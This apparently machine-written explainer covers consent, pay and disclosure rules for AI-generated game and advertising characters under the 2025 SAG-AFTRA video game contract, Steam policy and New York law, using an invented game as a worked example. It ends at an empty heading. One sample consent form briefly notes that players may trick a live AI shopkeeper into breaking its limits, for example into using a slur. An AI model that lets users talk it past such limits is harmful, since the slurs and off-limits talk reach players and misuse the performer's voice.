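# Disclosure and consent rules for AI-generated characters in games and entertainment

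## What AI-generated characters are and who sets rules for them

An AI-generated character is a figure in a game, film or advertisement whose voice, appearance, movement or dialogue was made wholly or partly with generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from data and produces new text, images, sound or video. Some of these characters speak in a real actor's copied voice, while others resemble no real person. Consent rules require a real person's permission to copy and use their voice, face or performance. Disclosure rules require telling the audience that AI made a character or other content. These rules come from contracts, store policies and statutes, each of which covers only some characters and binds only some companies, so a studio has to work out which rules apply to its own characters.

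Developers declared AI-made content in 49.9% of the games released in October 2026 on Steam, Valve's online store for PC games, up from 1.7% in January 2024, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). The figure comes from a community analysis of 63,600 releases and counts any declared AI content, including background paintings, so it is only a rough upper limit on the share of games with declared AI-generated characters. It also leaves out any AI content that developers chose not to declare.

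### How software generates a character

Software can generate a character's voice, face, movement and dialogue separately, and a studio can mix generated parts with human ones. To generate a voice, a developer trains a model on recordings of one person, and the model then turns text into speech in that person's voice, even if the person never spoke those sentences. SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen and voice performers, used a similar definition in its *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024), under which the voice's sound, tone, rhythm or cadence must stay recognisable in the synthesised speech.

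Image and video generators can create a character's face from a written description or from pictures of someone. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert in *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), game studios have long recreated performers through facial scanning and motion capture, which records an actor's movements and transfers them to a digital figure. A generative model trained on such recordings can produce gestures that no actor made.

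A language model generates the dialogue, either during development, when a writer can still cut a bad line, or while the game is running. In May 2025, players of the online game *Fortnite* could talk with the *Star Wars* villain Darth Vader. The game's maker, Epic Games (2025), said the character used Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash and ElevenLabs' speech model Flash v2.5. Vader spoke in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before.

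What counts as generative AI depends partly on how a rule is worded. The Interactive Media Agreement, the contract between SAG-AFTRA and major game companies, excludes "traditional AI" that performs a set function such as character animation, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. New York's law on advertisements is broader, covering figures made with generative AI "or a software algorithm". In *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, the law firm Cooley concludes that ordinary visual effects made without AI can bring an advertisement under the law. A digital human made with conventional effects could therefore need a label in a New York advertisement but fall outside the actors' AI terms.

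### Four cases

A digital replica is a digital copy of an identifiable performer that can produce performances the performer never gave. In the simplest case, the studio hires an actor and builds the replica from material the actor records. Under the Interactive Media Agreement, the replica may be vocal or visual and is made mainly from work the actor did under the same contract.

A studio can also copy someone it did not hire, for example by training a voice model on a podcast interview or by typing an actor's name into a generator and using the output. The contract's term for such a copy is an "independently created digital replica". According to Davis+Gilbert, the term covers only performers who have worked under one of the union's agreements within the previous three years. An athlete, a politician or a voice actor who has never taken a union job must rely chiefly on the right of publicity,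 a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness.

The term "synthetic performer" comes from New York's statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), and means a human-looking figure that is not recognisable as any real person. When the law took effect, Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) omitted the last condition and defined synthetic performers as digitally created media "that appear as a real person". That definition would include a replica of a film star, which the statute excludes.

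The difference between a copy and an invention is therefore whether anyone can recognise the person, and the union and the game companies argued over this point. In a bargaining document, SAG-AFTRA (2025) wanted a replica to count if it was "attributable to" a performer, which the studio's business records could show. The employers wanted it to count only if it was "readily identifiable" as the performer. The final contract's test is whether the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer, a phrase it does not clearly define. Davis+Gilbert read this to mean that a performance made from an actor's likeness, but altered until it is no longer identifiable as that actor, appears to be exempt, and they expect disputes with the union about where the line falls. If they are right, a studio could start from a real actor's recordings and end with something the contract treats much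 like an invented person.

Characters that talk live with players are defined by when the software generates their lines, not by whom they resemble, so they can overlap with any of the other types. Darth Vader in *Fortnite* was both a copy and a live character. Nobody at the studio hears a live line before the player does, and an actor whose voice delivers it cannot read the script in advance because there is none. The actors' contract uses the term "real-time generation" for dialogue that a replica voices while the player plays. Steam's broader term, "live-generated content", covers anything an AI makes while the game is running. It would include a shopkeeper who answers only in text, which the contract's term would not. Live characters are no longer confined to large studios. Epic has since released a tool that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk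 and respond to what players do, as Palumbo reported in *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations*.

### Consent and disclosure

A studio needs consent from the person it copies or, if that person has died, from someone entitled to speak for them, usually the estate. It must make disclosures to its audience, which may be players, viewers or people who see an advertisement. Studios must also tell performers certain things, such as whether a replica will talk live, but this notice is part of asking for consent properly, and players never see it.

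Meeting one of the two duties does not satisfy the other. A studio may have its actor's signed consent but leave the AI part of Steam's questionnaire blank. Another developer may describe its cloned voices to Steam accurately and in detail even though the actor never agreed to be copied. That description is no defence, because developers on Steam also promise Valve that their games contain no infringing content, according to Valve's *Content Survey* page.

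The case of Darth Vader in *Fortnite* shows that a company can meet its duties on disclosure and consent and still end up in a dispute. Jones's family agreed to the use of his voice and welcomed it publicly, and Epic told players that the character ran on AI. SAG-AFTRA nevertheless filed an unfair labor practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. The union said that it supported the right of estates to control replicas. It objected that Llama Productions, the company that had signed the union's contract for *Fortnite*, had used AI to replace the work of actors who used to imitate Vader's voice in games, without notice or bargaining. Jones's family had no standing to bargain for those actors.

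New York has put consent and disclosure into separate statutes. Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) describes two laws that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 11 December 2025. One strengthened control over the use of dead performers' likenesses, and the other requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The law firm Cooley reads the disclosure law as covering only figures not based on a real person, because people whom an advertiser copies already have publicity rights. This division makes legal sense but is odd for viewers, since the disclosure law requires a label on an advertisement with an invented person but not on one with an AI-generated copy of a famous actor.

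### Where the rules come from

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them. ScreenHub's *SAG-AFTRA has ratified its 2025 Video Game Agreement* lists nine for the current Interactive Media Agreement, including Insomniac Games, Llama Productions and the production companies of Activision, Electronic Arts and Take 2. The union negotiates separate contracts for different types of work. Its 2025 contracts for commercials have their own replica terms, including 48 hours' notice to the performer in most cases, according to DLA Piper (2025), so using an actor's game replica in a television commercial may require meeting a second set of terms.

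Store policies reach many more developers, because anyone who sells in the store must accept them, regardless of studio size or whether the studio employs union actors. Valve checks a developer's answers against the game before release. Valve's rules apply only on Steam, however, and a version of the same game on another store must follow that store's rules.

Statutes apply even to people who have signed no agreement, but each covers only certain people. New York's disclosure law applies to anyone who produces or creates an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer. It exempts the newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that carry the advertisement. Award bodies, such as the academy that gives the Oscars, have the narrowest reach, because their rules apply only to producers who enter for the award.

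Most of these rules are recent. In July 2023 developers reported that Valve was refusing games with AI content if the developers could not prove they held rights to the training data, according to The Decoder's *Valve tightens review process for games with generative AI content on Steam*. On 10 January 2024 Valve announced that it would accept most such games if developers described their use of AI, according to Wiggin's *Valve announces AI policy*. The video game actors' contract had been due to expire in November 2022, and the two sides extended it month by month until the union called a strike in July 2024, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). AI was the main sticking point. The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after reaching a tentative deal, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and on 9 July it announced that 95% of voting members had approved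 the contract, according to The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025). New York's advertising law took effect on 9 June 2026.

### An invented game

An invented game, *Harbour Nine*, will make the rules easier to compare. Its studio has signed the Interactive Media Agreement and sells the game on Steam. The game has three AI-generated characters:

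- A captain has 2,400 lines, which the studio generated before release in the voice of a union actor it hired.
- A shopkeeper talks live with players in the replicated voice of a second union actor.
- A presenter, an invented human who resembles no real person, appears in the game and in an advertisement for it that runs in New York.

The captain is only a copy of a hired performer. The shopkeeper is a copy and also a live character, so the studio has to meet the requirements for both. There is nobody to ask for consent to use the presenter. New York's law exempts advertisements for games and films from the label that the presenter's advertisement would otherwise seem to need. Cooley thinks a label is probably unnecessary when the same character also appears in the game. If the studio lent the presenter to a headphone company, the exemption would not cover that company's advertisements.

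*Harbour Nine* does not copy anyone the studio did not hire. It would if the captain's actor had turned down the job and the studio had typed the actor's name into a voice generator instead. The table lists the duties that each case may trigger for such a studio.

| Case | Consent | Union contract | Steam | New York advertisement label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a hired performer (the captain) | Yes, from the performer | Replica terms apply, including minimum pay | Declare as pre-generated content, Steam's term for content made with AI before release | No, if viewers can recognise the performer |
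| Copy of someone not hired (none in the game) | Usually yes, under the contract or the right of publicity | Applies only if the person has recent union work; pay is open to negotiation | Declare; the promise of no infringing content also matters | No, if viewers can recognise the person |
| Invented person (the presenter) | No one to ask | Replica terms appear not to apply | Declare as pre-generated content | Yes, unless the advertisement is for a game or film that uses the character in the same way |
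| Character that talks live (the shopkeeper) | Yes, if the voice is a replica; the performer must know that it will talk live | Separate minimum pay for real-time generation | Declare as live-generated content and describe the safeguards against illegal output | Only if the character also appears in an advertisement and resembles no real person |

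## How a game studio gets a performer's consent to a digital replica

The studio behind *Harbour Nine* needs signed consent from two actors, because it copies one voice for the captain and another for the shopkeeper. The Interactive Media Agreement applies to both replicas. Its current version runs from 8 November 2022 to 31 October 2028, and its AI terms are in the 2022-2028 Memorandum of Agreement. Frankfurt Kurnit found the full text consistent with the summary the union released before members voted. Slator described that summary in June 2025.

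The employers' last written offer, in SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), has longer wording for most of the clauses. It dates from 9 May 2025, some weeks before the deal, and the two sides changed parts of it, so it is a guide to how a clause works rather than the contract itself. For example, the offer limited real-time generation to replicas that come from union game work, but the final contract also covers live dialogue from independently created replicas, according to Davis+Gilbert.

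### Which kind of replica the studio is making

The studio first has to decide whether its software will produce a digital replica as the contract defines it, and if so, which kind. This determines how much the studio must tell the actor and whether the union's minimum pay applies.

A vocal digital replica can generate new performances in a specific performer's voice. Under the offer's definition, it must be made mainly from voice work that performer did under the Interactive Media Agreement, and it must replace the performer in speaking lines they never recorded. It must also be "objectively identifiable" as that performer, "including in the role of a character". Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) lists the same tests from the union's summary. The captain meets all of them if players or colleagues could tell whose voice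 it is.

The proviso that a replica be identifiable as the performer worries voice actors, who seldom use their everyday voice at work. In March 2025 SAG-AFTRA complained that its members mostly play characters who are not identifiable as them. An actor who voices a sea captain in a growl may be unrecognisable even to people who know him. The wording about the role of a character seems to help him, since people who know his earlier gruff characters could identify the performance as his. It is uncertain, though, who must be able to recognise the voice.

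The phrase "in place of that performer" ("in lieu of" in the contract) is another weakness. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), the employers had pointed out that studios have long created expressive characters without actors. The union feared that a company could use the phrase to argue that a replica had replaced nobody, so it tried to delete the phrase. Davis+Gilbert's account of the ratified contract still includes it.

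A visual digital replica has to meet similar tests for a performer's face and body, and it must also generate scripted cinematic content, meaning the film-like scenes that interrupt play. If the studio trained a model on an actor's movements and used it only to make a dockworker walk and climb during play, the result would not meet this definition.

An independently created digital replica comes from somewhere else. The conditions in the employers' offer are these:

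- The performer has worked under some SAG-AFTRA contract in the past three years. A television job or a commercial is enough.
- The replica comes mainly from performances outside the Interactive Media Agreement, or from a prompt that contains the performer's name.
- It produces work that the agreement would have covered if the performer had done it in person.
- The result is objectively identifiable as the performer.
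- The performer has no job under the agreement on the same game.

The last condition prevents a studio that hires an actor for one day on a game from copying her voice from a podcast for that game and claiming the lighter terms for independently created replicas. The other conditions, however, limit performers' protection. SAG-AFTRA called them "gates" and warned that a copy that fails any one of them gets no protection from the contract.

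### What the actor has to sign

Consent must be written, clear and conspicuous. The studio can get it in a separate document or in a clause of the employment contract. If it uses a clause, the performer must sign, tick or initial that clause separately; a general signature at the end of the contract is not enough.

The document must contain a "reasonably specific description" of how the studio intends to use the replica. Part of that description is a fixed list of facts about the role, which the replica clause borrows from an older part of the contract. SAG-AFTRA (2017) won the list in the settlement of its previous strike against game companies, which lasted from October 2016 to September 2017. Game companies are secretive, and actors had been accepting jobs without knowing what they were for. The list has ten items:

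1. the game's code name
2. whether it draws on an existing film, book, game or other published work
3. whether the performer is returning to an earlier role
4. the genre
5. any profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs
6. any stunts
7. the length of the role
8. any unusual terminology
9. any memorisation
10. any cue cards or other prompting devices

When a studio books an actor for an ordinary session, it has to supply these facts only as far as it knows them, and it can do so by phone. For a replica, the written consent must include them. SAG-AFTRA's explanation was that actors lose control when a replica speaks for them, because they cannot object to a line as they could in a recording booth. A few of the items do not suit replicas, since software does not memorise a script or read cue cards. The union offered to drop the last three items, along with stunts, for independently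 created replicas.

The studio must also tell the performer whether the replica will be used for real-time generation, which SAG-AFTRA compared to a chatbot in the actor's voice. Under the employers' offer, a studio that omits any of the required information must get separate consent for the roles concerned.

According to Davis+Gilbert, an independently created replica also needs written, separately signed consent with a reasonably specific description. Under the employers' offer, the studio had to give only the first five items on the list, and only as far as it knew them. The performer had no right to suspend this consent during a strike.

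### When the studio may ask

A studio must get an actor's consent before it uses their digital replica. When hiring the actor, it may ask for consent only for the game they are being hired to work on. For any other game, it has to make a new request later. Slator suggests that the purpose is to spare performers the pressure of agreeing to future uses in order to get the job. The studio therefore cannot rely on a clause in the actor's original contract that covers "any later games".

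Franchises are the exception, because a studio that tells the actor the game belongs to a named series may ask on the first day for consent to use the replica across the series. It must describe the intended use in the later games, and under the employers' offer it must agree on pay for each game separately. Slator says the description might cover the type of character, the context, the dialogue or the gameplay. The studio may not know these details before a sequel is written, but if it describes the sequel too loosely, it risks having no valid consent for it.

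According to SAG-AFTRA, the two sides still had not agreed on how to define a franchise on 2 May 2025. A numbered sequel to *Harbour Nine* would surely count as part of the same franchise, but a racing game in which the captain appears as a bonus driver might not, and a studio would be wise to ask the actor for consent again.

Smaller studios may work under a different union contract, the Tiered Independent Interactive Media Agreement, which has no such shortcut. Under it, performers consent to one project at a time, when the studio wants to use the replica. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive*, a company that buys a bankrupt studio's assets must get the performer's consent again before any future use.

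### Changed plans, death and strikes

Consent covers only the use the studio described, and Slator reports that it lapses automatically if the use no longer matches. If an actor agreed to be replicated as a gruff harbour master in an adventure story and the writers later turn the character into a torturer, the studio needs a new signature. Smaller changes are harder to judge, and Slator gives no threshold. A studio can protect itself by describing the character's whole arc, including scenes it may cut.

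A performer's consent continues after death, including for new scenes, unless the performer adds a sentence limiting it when signing. If the studio first asks for consent after the performer has died, the performer's representative decides. Under the employers' offer, the union decides if nobody can identify or find a representative.

Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*, which lists this among the union's gains. Slator makes the stronger claim that a strike automatically invalidates consent. A studio would have to obtain invalidated consent again, whereas suspended consent resumes when the strike ends. The employers' offer supports "suspend". It made suspension automatic for games the union was striking and required performers to send the studio written notice for other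 games.

Anything the replica generated before the suspension stays in the game. Performers also cannot withdraw a replica during a strike once the studio has built it into a game for real-time generation. The captain's actor could therefore stop the studio from generating line 2,401, but the shopkeeper would keep speaking new sentences in a striking actor's voice.

### Uses that need no consent

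Ordinary sound and image editing needs no permission. The contract calls these edits "processing practices", which include noise reduction, changes to pitch and timing, and the rigging that lets animators move a digital figure. The employers' offer also exempted a replica that alters a line but leaves it substantially as the performer recorded it. That would probably let the studio correct a mispronounced place name in one of the captain's lines.

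A studio may use a performer's replica without asking for pre-production material in a franchise the performer has already worked on. This material, which developers call "scratch" dialogue or "pre-viz", consists of rough placeholders that let a team test a scene before the real recording. Davis+Gilbert note that the exception does not cover anything the public will hear or placeholders for unrelated games. Under the employers' offer, the studio still owed the performer one scale payment. The studio cannot rely on this exception yet for *Harbour Nine* because it is the first game in its series, and neither actor has worked on the series before.

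A studio also doesn't need consent for an independently created replica if the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, would protect the use, such as in satire, criticism or a docudrama. A game that parodies a famous actor might qualify, but a studio should get legal advice before relying on this exception.

The studio also doesn't need consent if a third party authorized by the performer supplies the replica. An actor who licenses her voice to an AI voice library may find it in a major studio's game, and SAG-AFTRA warned members that the game contract would not apply to that use. Only the library's terms would then protect her, so she has to negotiate about game use when she signs with the library.

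### What the strike was about

Many of these clauses make more sense as the results of a long dispute. Talks began in October 2022, according to Slator's *Screen Actors Guild's New Game Localization Contract Limits AI Use for Dubbing*. The union ended the extension of the old contract in September 2023, ten months before the strike.

During the strike, SAG-AFTRA offered its *Interim Interactive Media Agreement* to any studio that wanted to keep hiring its members. The terms roughly show what the union would have chosen. The agreement defined a digital replica as any digital version of a performance that could generate new material, whether or not anyone could recognise the performer. The studio had to notify the performer at the audition or the job offer, whichever came first, and disclose any plan to blend several performers. It also had to say whether the dialogue was religious, backed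 a political position or candidate, or disparaged a legally protected group.

The large companies resisted much of this. Their positions are public mainly through charts the union made for its members in March and May 2025, so outsiders know the employers' reasons largely through the union's wording.

| Clause | Union, March 2025 | Employers, March 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recordings | Consent for any replica, whatever the date or source of the recordings | Only work recorded under the new contract | By May the employers accepted game work of any date; other sources fall under the independently created category |
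| Blended voices | Notice to the performer | No notice | The union had dropped the demand by May |
| Live replicas | Consent ends after five years unless the performer renews it | No end date | No end date, as the union conceded in May |
| Strikes | All consent to new material suspended | Suspended only for struck games, and never for live replicas | Performers can suspend consent, except for live replicas already in a game |
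| Placeholders | Consent always necessary | Pay but no consent within a franchise | The employers' version |
| Prompting an AI system | Consent if the prompt contains the performer's name or a character uniquely linked to the performer | Consent if it contains the performer's name | The employers' version |

The most basic dispute was over earlier recordings. Under the employers' March proposal, a company could have trained a voice model on an actor's old game sessions, or on YouTube clips, without asking. The union said this would make the whole AI section useless, which seems right, since a well-known voice actor may have decades of recordings from before 2025.

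The employers had a better case on live characters. Games have long assembled dialogue from recorded fragments while people play, and nearly all movement in a game responds to the player's input. A rule on anything "procedural", the employers' word, could have covered techniques that nobody objected to. The union agreed and proposed the narrower term "real-time generation". It also gave up its five-year limit, accepting that switching the function off in a released game may be too difficult and costly for a company.

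SAG-AFTRA argued that performers should be able to suspend consent during a strike, because otherwise a company could make them work through it against their will by generating new lines from their replicas. In the spring the employers accepted that performers could suspend consent, but only if they repaid a share of the money they had received for the replica. The union calculated that this could cost a performer $6,000 or more per game. Slator's account of the final terms contains no repayment condition. The last offer would still have let a studio finish generating material it had already paid for, so a studio should check the memorandum's wording on this point before planning around a strike.

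The union objected, unsuccessfully, to the exception that lets a company use a replica for placeholder dialogue without the actor's consent. When a strike stops actors from recording that dialogue, the company would otherwise have to find someone willing to stand in. Under the exception, it can use the replica instead, because the actor has no consent to suspend.

The deal that members ratified also raised pay by 15.17% immediately, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025), and ended nearly a year without work from these companies. The large majority in favor is therefore weak evidence of what members thought of any particular AI clause.

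### Consent forms for the captain and the shopkeeper

A form for the captain's actor could read as follows. The story details are invented, and pay would go in a separate clause.

> We want to copy your voice with AI software and use the copy to generate the dialogue of a harbour captain. The game, code-named Lantern, is a role-playing game with an original story, and you have not played this character before. The captain has about 2,400 lines. He first employs the player and later betrays them. His lines include swearing, descriptions of violence and some sailing terms, but no sexual content or racial slurs. The role has no stunts, and you will not need to memorise anything or read from cue cards. We will generate every line before release, and the copy will not create new dialogue while people play. We will ask you again before we use it in any other game. Sign here only if you agree to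 this use of your voice. Your signature on the employment contract does not count as agreement.

The form doesn't mention death or strikes because the contract's default rules cover both. An actor who wants different terms, such as consent that ends when he dies, should have them written in.

The shopkeeper's form needs the same facts about the game and the role, but the studio cannot state a number of lines and has to describe limits instead. The central paragraphs might say:

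> The shopkeeper will talk live with players. AI software will write new sentences during play and speak them in a copy of your voice. Neither you nor we can read those sentences in advance, and there is no limit on how many it will speak. We will instruct the software to talk about the shop, the town and the player's errands, and we will try to stop it from swearing, using slurs, or discussing sex, politics or religion. Players may sometimes get past these limits. Once the shopkeeper is in the game, you cannot withdraw your voice from it during a strike. This permission has no end date.

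The only clear requirements are the statement about real-time generation and the facts about the role. The items on politics and religion come from the union's interim terms, and neither Slator nor the law firms list them among the final contract's requirements. A studio should include them anyway, because a live character can end up talking about both, and a description that omits them is not very specific. The contract also doesn't appear to require the studio to explain the strike rule on the form, though that is the term an actor is most likely to regret not having understood.

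The sentence warning that players may get past the limits also protects the studio. If the form promised that the shopkeeper would never use a slur, and a player tricked the software into using one, the actor could argue that the use had departed from the description and that the consent had lapsed. Whether one bad line is enough is an open question, but the warning weakens the actor's argument.

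### Where a performer can still go without protection

Movement performers, whose bodies supply a character's walk, fall or sword stroke through motion capture, have the least protection. SAG-AFTRA reported that the employers did not regard movement work as "performance" at all. The employers also said that, except for voices and cinematic scenes, they lose track of whose recordings went where during development. The definitions fit that position closely, because studios usually blend movement from several people, which makes any one of them hard to identify, and the visual replica clause covers only scripted cinematic content. If the *Harbour Nine* studio trained a model on a stunt performer's fights and used it for every brawl on the docks, it would probably not need her consent for a replica. A separate one-time payment for reusing performances in other games partly makes up for this,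 but it gives her no right to refuse.

The "de minimis" limit is a problem for studios as well as actors. The ratified contract has a rule about replicas that mix sources, which was absent from the employers' May offer. According to Davis+Gilbert, any "de minimis" use of work under the game contract turns an otherwise independently created replica into a full digital replica, which requires minimum pay and the fuller consent. Under that reading, a replica made from ten hours of an actor's podcast and four minutes of her lines from an older union game would be a full digital replica, even though it comes mainly from the podcast.

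In law, "de minimis" usually means too small to matter, so one would expect the rule to apply only to larger amounts. The contract gives no figure under either reading, and the firm expects producers to struggle with the classification. A studio that uses an outside voice generator may not know which recordings the generator was trained on, and online gameplay videos contain many union performances. The cautious course is to keep old game sessions out of the training material entirely or to treat the replica as a full one from the start.

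The union tried hardest to close the gap left by prompts that use a character's name. If the studio types an actor's name into a generator, the result is an independently created replica and the studio needs her consent. It may not need consent if it types "the captain from *Harbour Nine*", a name it owns, even though the result may sound just as much like the actor. But the origin of the recordings also counts, so a voice model that the studio trained on her sessions as the captain is a vocal digital replica whatever the prompt. The gap remains when the studio uses a general-purpose generator and nobody can show that the voice came mainly from one actor's work.

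In May SAG-AFTRA proposed a rule that did not depend on the prompt. If a company intentionally used generative AI to produce a performance that was objectively identifiable as a particular performer's, the result would count as a replica. An accidental resemblance would not. The employers' final offer a week later did not contain the rule. Instead the companies acknowledged that the contract does not address every form of digital replica, and promised to follow applicable law for the rest. An actor whose replica the contract does not cover therefore has to rely on the right of publicity, which differs from state to state.

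## What replica use costs and what studios must report

Once the two actors in *Harbour Nine* have signed, the studio must pay them for speech their vocal replicas generate. The Interactive Media Agreement sets most of that pay by the line. A performer receives one session fee for every 300 lines a replica generates, according to Slator's report on the union's summary. A line averages ten words, so 300 lines are about 3,000 words. A single sound, such as a monster's roar or a grunt of effort, also counts as a line.

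The session fee is scale, the union's minimum pay for a recording session. For a voice performer it is now about $1,169, a figure calculated from SAG-AFTRA's wage tables. The last table under the old contract lists $956.75 for a four-hour day in up to three voices. The 2025 deal raised that by 15.17% to $1,102, the amount listed in SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table*. Two further rises of 3%, on 1 November 2025 and 1 November 2026, bring the fee to $1,169. Another 3% follows in November 2027.

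### The captain's 2,400 lines

The captain's lines make eight blocks of 300, so his actor earns eight session fees, or $9,352. The studio also pays 17.5% of that, or $1,637, into the union's health and retirement plans. That rate has applied since 31 October 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit.

The contract also has a bonus that grows with the number of sessions a performer works on one game. Under the employers' last offer of May 2025, the studio converts generated lines into sessions to calculate this bonus, and adds any sessions the actor spent recording material for the replica. The captain's actor would have at least eight sessions. The bonus is $285 for each session from the seventh to the tenth, so his seventh and eighth would bring him $570. He also gets ordinary pay for the hours he spends recording material for the replica.

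A studio could miscount lines in several ways. If the writers give the captain long speeches that average 15 words, his 2,400 script entries contain 36,000 words. At ten words per line, that is 3,600 lines and twelve fees, or $14,028. The phrase "on average" leaves some doubt about which count applies, and a studio that budgets by words is less likely to face a claim later. A studio could also undercount by ignoring partial blocks. SAG-AFTRA summarised the rate for its members as "scale/portion of 300 lines", which suggests that line 2,401 would cost a ninth full fee.

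It is less clear whether discarded versions count toward the actor's pay. Frankfurt Kurnit describe the pay as depending on the number of lines generated. If a studio generated each of the captain's lines ten times before it liked the result, a literal reading would give him 24,000 lines and his actor 80 fees. This is probably not what anyone intended, since the employers' offer tied payment to use in a publicly released version of the game. It would still be sensible for the actor's contract to say that rejected versions don't count.

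For a replica of a performer's face or body, the studio instead estimates how many production days the performer would have needed to do the work in person, and pays scale for each day. The employers' offer required a good-faith estimate based on objective criteria, but left out overtime, meal breaks and rest periods, which would have raised the cost of a real shoot. If the studio replicates both voice and appearance for the same content, it pays the greater of the two amounts. So if the studio also replicated the captain's face for film-like scenes and estimated five days of work, the eight fees for his voice would probably cover the face as well.

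### The shopkeeper and unlimited use

When a character's dialogue is generated in real time, nobody can count the lines in advance, so the contract sets a flat minimum of 7.5 times scale. At the present rate that is $8,768, plus $1,534 in benefit contributions. The employers' offer added the maximum session bonus. Actors may negotiate for more, and well-known ones presumably would.

The minimum equals the pay for 2,250 ordinary lines, which makes the shopkeeper slightly cheaper than the captain even though the shopkeeper speaks far more lines. Suppose 100,000 people play the game and each hears 20 of the shopkeeper's lines. Those two million lines would cost $7.8 million at the captain's rate of about $3.90 a line, but the flat fee works out at less than half a cent a line. The comparison shows how little the minimum depends on use, though it is a poor measure of what the actor has lost,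 because no studio would have paid the larger sum.

The payment appears to cover the life of the game. The employers' last offer tied it to a single game and gave no end date, and by 2 May SAG-AFTRA had dropped its demand for annual payment. The union still asked for the clause to expire with the contract, leaving existing deals in force, because nobody yet knew how live replicas would affect actors' work. The employers' offer a week later did not include the expiry. ISA's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* confirms that the ratified deal includes the 7.5 multiple, and accounts of the deal mention no renewal fee.

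The companies had wanted a second flat price of six times scale, which would have let a studio generate unlimited dialogue or cinematic performance with a replica for three years. The studio could have renewed for another three by paying the same again. The union objected that studios could choose the flat price only when it was cheaper than the line rate. An actor whose replica did four sessions' worth of work would get four fees, while one whose replica did 40 sessions' worth would get six. At today's rate, the second actor would receive $7,014 instead of $46,760. SAG-AFTRA said that most performers work fewer than about seven sessions under this contract, but that leads and some movement performers work 10, 40 or 70.

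Employers argued that some uses are hard to track. That is a fair point about live dialogue but a much weaker one about scripted lines, which studios already count. The union said it asked why scripted lines needed a flat price and never got an answer.

The 600% option seems to have been removed before the deal. The employers' last offer marks its edits, and the clauses after the option move up one letter, as they would if the companies had deleted it. Neither the union's announced terms nor the law firms' accounts of the ratified contract include the option. The offer's bonus clause still refers to "unlimited lines", perhaps as a leftover. A studio that hopes to pay a flat price for pre-generated dialogue should therefore check that the option is in the memorandum before budgeting for it.

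### Replicas with no set price

The line rate does not apply to independently created replicas. If the studio had built the captain from an actor's podcast, the studio and the actor could have agreed on any price. Davis+Gilbert notes that real-time generation is an exception, with a set minimum whichever kind of replica is used. Under the employers' offer, the actor also had to bargain for health and retirement contributions, which come automatically with other replica work.

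The classification problem described earlier can therefore be expensive. An actor might accept $2,000 for a captain voiced by a copy made from her podcast recordings. If adding a few minutes of her old union sessions made that copy a full replica, the studio would owe at least $9,352 plus contributions.

### Using a performance again in a second game

Under the employers' offer, the same minimums apply to each game, so reusing a replica in a sequel saves the studio only the cost of building it again. If the captain returns in a sequel with 1,200 lines, his actor earns four more fees. A live shopkeeper in the sequel would cost another 7.5 fees.

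When a studio reuses recorded movement or another visual performance in another of its games, it owes a Secondary Performance Payment, which GamesBeat listed among the union's gains. The employers' offer set the payment at 125% of scale for each session in which the performer recorded the material if the studio pays within 90 days of the session, and 135% if it pays later. The offer excluded voice recordings, which have their own older rules. Under those terms, a stunt performer who spent three sessions recording the dock brawls in *Harbour Nine* would receive 3.75 extra session fees if the studio paid within 90 days, or 4.05 if it paid later.

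Waiting will usually make sense for the studio, because paying early saves money only if the chance of reuse is above roughly 93% (1.25 divided by 1.35), and few studios can be that sure about a game they have not yet planned. Either way, the studio pays once, however many later games use the material. SAG-AFTRA called this a buyout in perpetuity.

It may also be hard to tell when the payment is due, since it covers the kind of movement work that the employers say they lose track of. The employers offered to let the union ask once a year for reasonable information about the previous twelve months' payments. The union replied that games take much longer than a year to make.

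### The usage report

Within 90 days of a game's release, the studio must send each replicated performer a report. It has to identify the characters that used the replica and explain how the studio calculated the pay. If *Harbour Nine* came out on 1 March 2027, both actors should have their reports by 30 May.

The captain's report might list one character, a harbour captain, with 2,400 lines and eight session fees. His actor can check that the character matches the consent form, divide the lines by 300, and compare the result with the fees he received. If the game contained 3,000 lines, he would be two fees short. The union cared about the line count because it would be laborious to work out from the game itself, since a player hears only some of the dialogue in any one playthrough.

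SAG-AFTRA did not get everything it asked for. It wanted the report to give both the amount of material and the payment, but the employers' offer required a description of the calculation "or the negotiated payment". An actor who had agreed on a lump sum might therefore learn only the sum he already knew, and could not tell whether it exceeded the minimum. The union also wanted a description of how the studio had used the replica, but the offer required only a description of the characters. If the writers had turned a harbour captain into a torturer, the report could still describe him as a "harbour captain".

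The shopkeeper's actor learns the least from her report. Her pay doesn't depend on the number of lines, so the studio has no reason to report that number, and the shopkeeper will keep speaking long after the 90 days end. The report may also leave out lines added in later updates, since the offer had a single deadline tied to release. An actor who wants more information should ask for it when she signs, such as a yearly line count and a sample of transcripts. Slator says the union plans to check the reports for companies that are breaking the contract.

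### The Replica Studios agreement

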